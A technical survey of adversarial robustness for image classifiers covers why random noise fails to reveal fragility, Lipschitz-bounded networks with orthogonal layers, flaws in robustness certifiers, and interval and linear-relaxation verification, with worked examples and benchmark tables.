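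Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove the corresponding result for labels. Suppose an input lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and we add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it, with δ ≥ ε. The probability that the noise changes the label is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With n = 3,072, this is about 3 in 10²⁸ when the noise is five times as large as the smallest attack, and about 1 in 10 million when it is ten times as large as that attack.

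They attacked ordinarily trained networks, then added 2,000 random perturbations to each image for which an attack had worked. These perturbations were up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the smallest successful attack on the same image. For the three smaller datasets, each network separated only two classes, and the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

| Data | Test accuracy | Images an attack could flip | Flipped by noise, 2× | 5× | 10× |
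|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The noise columns give the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the predicted class. A developer who tested the CIFAR-10 networks with noise twice as large as the attacks would have found almost no failures, although attacks succeeded on nine images in ten.

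The theorem predicts fewer failures than the experiments found. For CIFAR-10, 2,000 noise samples at ten times the attack size should flip an image with a probability of at most about 1 in 5,000, but they flipped 40.6% of the images. The real boundary may curve towards the image or lie closer than the attack found. The theorem explains why noise is a poor test but does not predict how often noise will succeed.

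Sutton and colleagues also construct a case in which random noise does reveal the problem. If the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, random perturbations still have a fixed chance of crossing it. A modest margin therefore makes the fragility harder to detect, because it stops random noise but not an attacker. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images lowered accuracy a lot and did little to prevent attacks.

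### Features that discard directions

A classifier that discards part of its input can be too stable for one class and too fragile for another. In a synthetic task that Jacobsen and colleagues took from earlier work, inputs lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier estimates the radius from only 490 of the coordinates and is almost always right on random test points. An attacker can start on the inner sphere and enlarge the ten ignored coordinates until the input reaches the outer sphere, while the classifier still labels it "inner". The attacker can also start on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates the classifier uses, and enlarge the other ten to keep the input on that sphere, which changes the classifier's label to "inner".

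Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that the second failure explains adversarial examples in general. They compare networks with the minimum-distance classifier, which gives an input the label of the nearest known example. Their first model has d examples, each its own class, with d coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Any two examples are then about √(2d) apart, so the minimum-distance classifier withstands perturbations up to about half that length. But they prove that a linear network whose scores are exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for all others fails under a perturbation whose size does not grow with d. The network's robustness is therefore about 1/√d of the best possible.

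In the proof, exact scores require the score for one class to be zero at the other d − 1 examples, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one direction. An example has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction is typically about 1, and the attacker only has to cancel that component.

The requirement of exact scores is doing most of the work here. The minimum-distance classifier picks the class k with the largest value of

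x_k · x − ½‖x_k‖²,

where x_k is the example of that class. This is a linear head with weight vector x_k and a constant. A linear network can therefore label all the examples correctly and be as robust as the best classifier, provided that it need not produce scores of exactly 1 and 0. The theorem describes one way of fitting the data, and whether it applies to real networks depends on whether training leads to that solution.

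Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. In a second model, each input is a random mixture of d signs, each +1 or −1, and the last sign is the label. They trained linear networks with d = 12 in 50 runs. Twenty runs reached perfect training accuracy, and in 18 of these the network learned nearly the predicted direction. In those 18, the attack needed on average 36% of the perturbation that would fool the minimum-distance classifier, close to the predicted 33%. For ReLU networks the figure was also about 33%. However, the inputs had only 12 coordinates, and for the linear networks they made the 11 irrelevant signs five times stronger than the one that determined the label.

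They also give a rule of thumb for any network. Let θ be the angle between the direction in which the score difference changes fastest and the direction from the input to the nearest example of another class. If the score difference is about equally steep everywhere along both routes, an attacker needs to move the input only about |cos θ| times the distance to that example, or a tenth of the distance when cos θ = 0.1. If the score difference is instead flat near the input, the attacker must move it farther than the rule predicts.

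Gao and colleagues reject the idea that the difference between random and worst-case perturbations explains fragility, since the best classifier also shows this difference. In their first model, the minimum-distance classifier withstands random perturbations of length proportional to d but worst-case ones of length proportional only to √d. The network withstands random perturbations of length proportional to √d but worst-case ones of only constant length. Their argument is compatible with the results of Sutton and colleagues. The difference explains why noise tests fail to detect fragility, while compression offers a reason why networks are more fragile than they need to be.

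### Features that add directions

The opposite worry is that a classifier uses features it does not need. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, compare a classifier with an oracle, such as a human annotator, whose labels count as correct. Both extract features and then apply a simple decision rule. Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that are close in the oracle's feature space and have the same oracle label.

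Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that a classifier is strong-robust if and only if inputs that are close in the oracle's features are also close in the classifier's. A classifier that uses all the oracle's features and one more is therefore not strong-robust, however accurate it is, because an attacker can make a large change to the extra feature, which the oracle does not use. They conclude that robustness depends on the features and not on the head.

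The theorem assumes that the classifier is "continuous almost everywhere". Under Wang and colleagues' unusual definition, two inputs whose features lie within some fixed distance of each other must have the same label with probability 1. Inputs close to the decision boundary violate this, so the assumption holds only if such inputs never occur. This amounts to assuming that all the data satisfy the margin condition, which excludes any fragility caused by the head.

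Even with this assumption, one half of the theorem fails. Suppose the first coordinate, x₁, of every input is at least 1 or at most −1, and the oracle labels inputs by its sign. A classifier extracts both x₁ and x₂, but its head gives x₂ a weight of zero. Inputs with nearby features always get the same label, as the assumption requires. The classifier has an unnecessary feature, so by the theorem it should not be strong-robust. Yet it agrees with the oracle on every input, and the extra feature does no harm because the head does not use it.

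In a trained network, the harmful features may also be hard to separate from the useful ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested this with a classifier that had learned only fragile features. To train it, they gave each CIFAR-10 image a random new label and added a small perturbation that made an existing network predict that label, so that only the fragile features matched the labels. They then tested it on generated images in which only the features of an adversarially trained network were informative.

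If fragile and robust features responded to unrelated patterns, the classifier should have scored about 10%, the chance level. It got 21% to 23% of these images right. As a control, Springer and colleagues trained a second classifier with robust features that pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy in this control was still 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, and 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. The effect on CIFAR-10 is small but in the expected direction. It suggests that some fragile features respond to small parts of the same patterns as robust ones, such as a cat's whiskers, so removing fragile features could also remove useful information. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that a fragile feature may be a compressed part of a robust one.

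### Robust decisions from unstable features

A head can cancel unstable features without giving any of them a weight of zero. Suppose an input has two coordinates and the feature map computes

z₁ = 100x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 100x₂.

A small change in x₂ moves each feature a hundred times as far, so both features are very unstable. With a budget of 0.1, the features can drift by about 14.1. Two heads use these features, and each decides between two classes by the sign of its score. The table compares the heads at the input (1, 0), whose features are (0, 1).

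| | Head using z₂ | Head using z₂ − z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Score as a function of the input | x₁ + 100x₂ | x₁ |
| Score at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised margin | 1 | 0.71 |
| Distance from input to boundary | 0.01 | 1 |
| Robust at ε = 0.1 | no | yes |

The first head is a hundred times more fragile than the second, even though its normalised margin is larger. The second head subtracts one feature from the other, so the unstable part cancels. Dividing the second head's normalised margin by the feature map's Lipschitz constant, about 141, gives a valid certificate of only 0.005, although the true distance to the boundary is 1. The whole function from input to score has a Lipschitz constant of about 100 with the first head and exactly 1 with the second. Dividing each head's score by this constant gives its true distance to the boundary.

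## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant from input to score

The two heads in the last example use the same unstable features, and we can tell them apart only by bounding the change in the scores. The most direct way to get such a bound is to build the network from layers that each have a known Lipschitz constant. The product of these constants is an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant from input to score, including the head. For every input, the margin divided by L gives a certificate, up to a small constant factor.

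### The Lipschitz-margin certificate

If the score function has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most L, the label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

margin / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because a change of length d in the scores narrows the gap most when it lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by d/√2 each. If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 1.2 and 0.7, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. At that distance, the two scores could at worst meet at 0.95. The factor √2 becomes 2 for ℓ∞ perturbations and 1 for ℓ1, if L is defined in the same norm.

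The formula needs only the network's ordinary output, so computing a certificate takes a single forward pass. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) contrasts this with randomized smoothing, which may need 100,000 noisy copies of each input and usually allows a failure rate of about 0.1%.

If the head is linear, we can often get a larger radius by using the margin condition instead. The bound on the feature drift is then Kε, where K is the combined Lipschitz constant of the layers before the head.

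### Why a large margin is not enough

Brau and colleagues plot how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, has a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Although the ordinary network's margin is thirty times as large, the distance to its decision boundary is less than a third of the other network's certified radius.

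The ResNet also has a finite Lipschitz constant, as does any feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention. But nobody knows its value, and multiplying the layers' constants after ordinary training gives a bound too large to be useful. For AlexNet, the bound is 793,000, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.000009. Designers therefore have to set the constant when they design the network, and most choose L = 1.

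### Layers that preserve length

We can easily limit every layer to a constant of 1 by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but the resulting bound may still be much too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 4. Dividing each matrix by its norm reduces the product to 1 and the true constant to 1/4. All scores, and therefore all certificates, are then four times smaller than they need to be.

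Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste because multiplying by one preserves the length of every vector. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of orthogonal layers is therefore exactly the product of the layers' constants. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, but it can still preserve length in all the others.

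Brau and colleagues sort the methods for training such layers by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimiser.

### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks, which Brau and colleagues credit to Cisse and colleagues (2017), add a penalty to the training loss for every weight matrix W:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F.

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal.

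The penalty changes the singular values of W, which are the factors by which W stretches vectors along its principal directions. The largest is the spectral norm. When β and the step size are both ½, a gradient step on the penalty alone replaces each singular value σ with (3σ − σ³)/2. Starting from 0.5, repeated steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

During training, each update on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrective steps afterward, so the layers end up only nearly orthogonal. Small errors compound across layers. If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm of 1.01, the product is about 1.37, which reduces every certified radius by 27%. The certificates remain valid as long as we compute the actual norms after training instead of assuming they equal 1.

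### Weights computed from free parameters

The second approach makes the constraint impossible to violate. Gradient descent adjusts a matrix V without restriction, and a fixed formula turns V into an orthogonal weight matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has linearly independent columns and fewer columns than rows.

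The proof that W is orthogonal is short. Let P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the matrix that projects any vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P, and P is also symmetric. Therefore

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). This W is a reflection, since it sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, −1) unchanged. With more columns, W reverses every direction in the space they span. V needs fewer columns than rows because a square V would make W equal −I whatever the parameters.

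A convolution needs an extra step, because making each small filter orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues apply the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. They apply the formula above to each matrix and transform the result back. Since the Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a fixed factor, the complete convolution is orthogonal. The method requires a transform in each direction and arithmetic with complex numbers.

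Earlier constructions rely on approximations that can break the guarantee. SOC computes a matrix exponential from only the first few terms of an infinite series, so its layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. LOT finds a matrix square root by Newton's method, an iteration that the block reflector doesn't need. Lai and colleagues found that a common random initialisation made LOT's layers non-orthogonal even with 64-bit numbers.

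These formulas may produce only some of the orthogonal matrices. A block reflector is always symmetric, so a single layer cannot rotate a plane by 90 degrees. The Cayley transform, another popular choice, cannot produce a matrix that reverses any direction, as Luo and colleagues point out. Networks built from block reflectors were nonetheless about as accurate as the alternatives, or slightly more accurate, in experiments with the same overall architecture.

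### Optimising over orthogonal matrices

The third approach stores the orthogonal matrix itself and changes how the optimiser updates it. The orthogonal matrices form a manifold, a smooth curved surface within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves this surface. Starting at the 2 × 2 identity, a step might add the matrix A with rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0). The result stretches every vector by about 0.5%, which would compound over a thousand such steps to a factor of about 145.

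Multiplying by the matrix exponential of A instead of adding A fixes this. The exponential of this A is a rotation by 0.1 radians, which preserves length exactly. More generally, the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface, then uses the exponential to follow the surface in the remaining direction.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made this fast enough for networks with billions of parameters. Large models train with small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate, so each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. The truncation errors accumulate slowly, so the optimiser replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

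This method works for matrices but not directly for convolutions, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation function. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from neighbouring pixels.

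### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with L = 1 and tiny margins gives valid certificates, but their radii are too small to be useful. Training therefore has to widen the margins. An input is certified at radius ε when its margin exceeds √2 Lε, so training can aim for margins above that value.

One method, which Brau and colleagues trace to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018), subtracts this amount from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. With L = 1 and ε = 0.4, the amount is 0.57. If the true class scores 1.2 and its rival 0.7, the loss uses 0.63 for the true class. Because 0.63 is below 0.7, the correct prediction counts as a mistake until its margin exceeds 0.57.

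GloRo, the method of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε, or a finer version that uses a separate constant for each pair of classes. In the example, the extra class scores 1.27 at ε = 0.4, which is higher than the top class, so the input is not certified. At ε = 0.3 its score drops to 1.12, below the top class, and the input is certified. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes trains the network to make predictions that are both correct and certified.

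Lai and colleagues argue that widening every margin at once is the wrong aim. They prove a lower bound on the average margin loss that rises as the network's capacity falls, and a small Lipschitz constant limits that capacity. A loss that keeps rewarding wider margins can therefore spend the capacity on images that are already safe. Their logit annealing loss is

−T (1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the true class after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all scores by the temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β makes the loss fade for images with wide margins. With β = 2 and p = 0.9, for example, it reduces the loss to a hundredth.

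On CIFAR-100, this loss gave a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.258 for plain cross-entropy and 0.275 for a loss that rewards margins without limit, which also spread the radii more widely. On ImageNet, the new loss alone raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. A better pooling layer and the block reflectors each added half a percentage point, so the loss accounted for more than half of the total gain.

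### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lai and colleagues built the network BRONet from block reflectors. The tables compare it with LipNeXt, using ℓ2 radii on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. "Generated images" means that the training set also included images generated by a diffusion model.

| CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
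|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar sizes, LipNeXt is about as accurate as BRONet on clean images and certifies more images, especially at the largest radius. Making LipNeXt four times larger without adding data improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images to the training data largely prevented it.

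The choice of training target also matters. AOL, an older network with nearly orthogonal layers, certifies 49.0% at 108/255 without generated images. This is more than any network in the first three rows, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

| ImageNet | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
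| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet at radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt model's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained without generated images, but only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with them, despite LipNeXt having over twenty times as many parameters. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at radius 1, where its certified accuracy is 8 points higher than that of LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network, and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high.

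Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered the largest model's clean accuracy by 16 points. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as they made the network four times wider, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers.

These radii are small. A budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, the same budget changes each value by less than a tenth of a step. Even the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table, 108/255 or about 0.42, is below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

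### Segmentation and attack detection

The same bound covers tasks with many decisions per input. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, so each pixel has its own margin and certified radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an attacker has to share one budget among all the pixels. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change a set of pixel labels only if the squared radii of those pixels sum to at most ε². If three pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change at most two of them, because the two smallest squared radii, 0.09 and 0.16, already sum to the limit of 0.25.

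Massena and colleagues bound the damage to an image by sorting the correctly labelled pixels by radius and adding up the squared radii until the budget runs out. This takes less than 0.1 seconds for an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing with comparable certificates. The bound is pessimistic because there may be no single perturbation that produces all the score changes it allows.

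*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lipschitz bound to detect attacks. If a perturbation of size at most ε changes the label, the new label's margin is at most √2 Lε. A classifier that refuses every input with a margin this small therefore refuses every successful attack of that size, but it also refuses clean inputs with equally small margins.

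With an ordinary pretrained network, Zhang and colleagues have to estimate L near each input, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is large enough. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused every attack they tested, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks. But at ε = 0.5, one detector also refused 93.6% of clean images. This fell to 32.2% when the classifier was adversarially trained.

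### What a 1-Lipschitz network can express

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have a complicated decision boundary. For any two-class problem, we can define a score whose size is the distance to the boundary and whose sign gives the class. This score is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificates are exact. Whether a network can represent it depends on the architecture, and ordinary ReLU layers are weak in this respect.

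The absolute value |x| shows the problem. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it reaches the Lipschitz bound of 1. Suppose the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, which preserves length. ReLU sets one output to zero and leaves the other at |x|/√2. The best output layer with a norm of 1 then gives |x|/2, which has half the slope we need.

GroupSort, an activation function that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the values within small groups instead of setting any to zero. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. In the example, GroupSort returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and subtracting the second from the first with weights of 1/√2 gives exactly |x|. Brau and colleagues report a theorem that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. The theorem uses the ℓ∞ norm and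 does not transfer automatically to ℓ2.

ReLU networks can avoid the problem with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. For example, x + 2 max(−x, 0) equals |x| and uses only one ReLU. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The question is open in general for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

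These theorems are consistent with the experiment in which Béthune and colleagues used a 1-Lipschitz network to memorise random labels. They are also consistent with the capacity limit of Lai and colleagues, because that limit concerns the width of the margins. Two inputs that are 0.2 apart and have different labels cannot both have a certified radius above 0.1, however expressive the network is.

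### Why standard attention has no global bound

Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, replaces each token (for an image, the vector representing one patch) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on inner products between tokens, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights. According to Brau and colleagues, Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

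We can see why with two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, and with all learned weights equal to 1. The output for the first token is pa + (1 − p)b, where

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(a − b))).

At a = 0 the two tokens have equal weight, and the output changes with a at a rate of ½ + b²/4. This rate grows without bound as b increases (it is 100.5 for b = 20 and about 10,000 for b = 200), so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all b. Limiting the size of the tokens makes the constant finite, but in this example it grows with the square of the limit.

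Some researchers have replaced attention's inner product with a negative squared distance, which gives a finite bound that worsens with the number of tokens. Others use a scaled cosine similarity and replace layer normalisation, which can magnify differences without limit when a token's entries are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt takes some design ideas from transformers, but it uses shifts instead of attention and adapts its overall layout from LiResNet, a convolutional network.

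### When the certifier itself is wrong

The certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, but the certifier program rounds its results and may have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published GloRo program.

The most serious flaw made the program compute a constant that was far too small for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the computed constant shrank sharply. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were correctly classified and certified at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples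 within that distance for 8,682 of the certified digits.

A second bug certified at every radius any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. The third bug was that rounding could turn the Lipschitz constant of a layer with very small weights into zero.

Power iteration, the usual method for computing a spectral norm, can underestimate the Lipschitz constant even when it is implemented correctly. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it repeatedly by WᵀW, and returns ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. This ratio cannot exceed the spectral norm, so stopping early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large.

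Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW n times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and then takes the square root n times. Each replacement squares the spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the answer is always an upper bound. The table compares the methods for a matrix that stretches one coordinate by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. Power iteration starts from (0.1, 1).

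| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 3.0001 |

Stopping power iteration after one step would make the certified radius 40% too large. If it started from (0, 1), it would return 1 at every step.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration with exact fractions, and proved with the program verifier Dafny that the code meets its specification. It certified 95.74% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified GloRo program on the same network. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. On CIFAR-10, its network had 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at ε = 0.141 (36/255). That certified accuracy is less than half of what BRONet achieves with generated images.

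The proof still assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers. Real networks round every operation, and rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this matters for the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. With standard 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates, but at radii of about 0.000002 or less. Murray also searched around the certified test images at the usual radii and found none.

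An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and had the output layer subtract the effect. With exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test digits at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that distance that the network labeled differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

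To prevent false certificates, Murray bounds the rounding error separately, over every input within the budget, and requires a margin that covers both this error and the Lipschitz term. The new check rejected all the false certificates he had found. It lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error in advance with a 64-bit run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

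The number of inputs the check certifies depends heavily on the number format. With 64-bit numbers it certified the same inputs as with exact arithmetic, and with 16-bit numbers it certified none. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with less precision than the one Murray tested. Certification need not use the same precision as training, but Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid now depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

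## Verification and certified training

The certificates of a Lipschitz-bounded network depend on specially designed layers and on a constant that holds for every input. Verification takes an ordinary trained network, one input and a budget, and calculates how low the top class's lead can fall within that budget. Most of this work uses ℓ∞ budgets, for which the allowed inputs form a box.

### Propagating a box

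Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU features and a linear head for two classes:

z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0),

s_A = 2z₁ + 2.2 and s_B = z₁ + z₂.

At the input (1, 0), both features are 1, so A scores 4.2 and B scores 2. With a budget of 0.5, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore lie between 0 and 2. ReLU leaves these ranges unchanged, so the feature box is [0, 2] × [0, 2].

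The same arithmetic works for any linear layer with weights W and constants b. If m holds the midpoints of the incoming ranges and r their half-widths, the outgoing ranges have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, we apply the function to both ends of each range.

The feature box limits the drift of each feature, but we still have to work out what this means for the label. If we bound the scores separately, A scores at least 2.2 and B at most 4, which does not settle the matter. These two extremes are incompatible, however, because the first requires z₁ = 0 and the second z₁ = 2. The score difference is

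s_A − s_B = z₁ − z₂ + 2.2,

which is at least 0 − 2 + 2.2 = 0.2 over the same feature box, so A always wins. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, states the general rule for a linear head: use the lower bound of every feature that has a positive weight in the score difference, and the upper bound of every feature that has a negative weight. This is why *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines IBP as a method for bounding score differences, not scores.

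With a budget of 1, even this calculation fails. Both features now range from 0 to 3, and the lower bound is 0 − 3 + 2.2 = −0.8. But z₂ reaches 3 only at the input (2, −1), where z₁ is 1. The feature box contains the combination (0, 3), which no allowed input produces. The true minimum of the score difference is 0.2, so the label is safe although IBP cannot prove it.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method must track how the features vary together. Linear relaxation does this by bounding each unit with linear functions of its input instead of constants. CROWN, introduced in 2018, is the best-known version.

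Suppose a unit's weighted input p ranges from l to u. If p cannot change sign, ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. A unit is unstable if l < 0 < u. Its output then lies below the line that joins the two ends of its graph, and above any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αp ≤ max(p, 0) ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

In the example with budget 1, both weighted inputs range from −1 to 3. Since z₁ has a positive weight in the score difference, we use its lower line, with α = 1. Since z₂ has a negative weight, we use its upper line, ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Substituting both gives

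s_A − s_B ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 1.45.

With x₁ at least 0 and x₂ at least −1, the right-hand side is at least −0.3. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound. Here the best slope is ¾, which gives a bound of −0.05. In deeper networks, CROWN starts from the score difference and substitutes such lines layer by layer until the expression contains only the inputs.

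The table gives the lower bound on the score difference at three budgets. A positive number proves that the label cannot change.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding each score separately | −1.8 | −2.8 | −3.8 |
| Score difference over the feature box | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 1.2 | 0.45 | −0.3 |
| Linear relaxation, best α | 1.2 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
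| True minimum | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

### Branch and bound

When the relaxation is too loose, we can split the problem into cases. At budget 1, the looseness comes from the upper line for z₂, so we split on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then z₂ = 0 and the score difference is at least 2.2.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then z₂ is exactly x₁ − x₂. Together with z₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, this makes the score difference at least 2x₂ + 2.2, which is at least 0.2.

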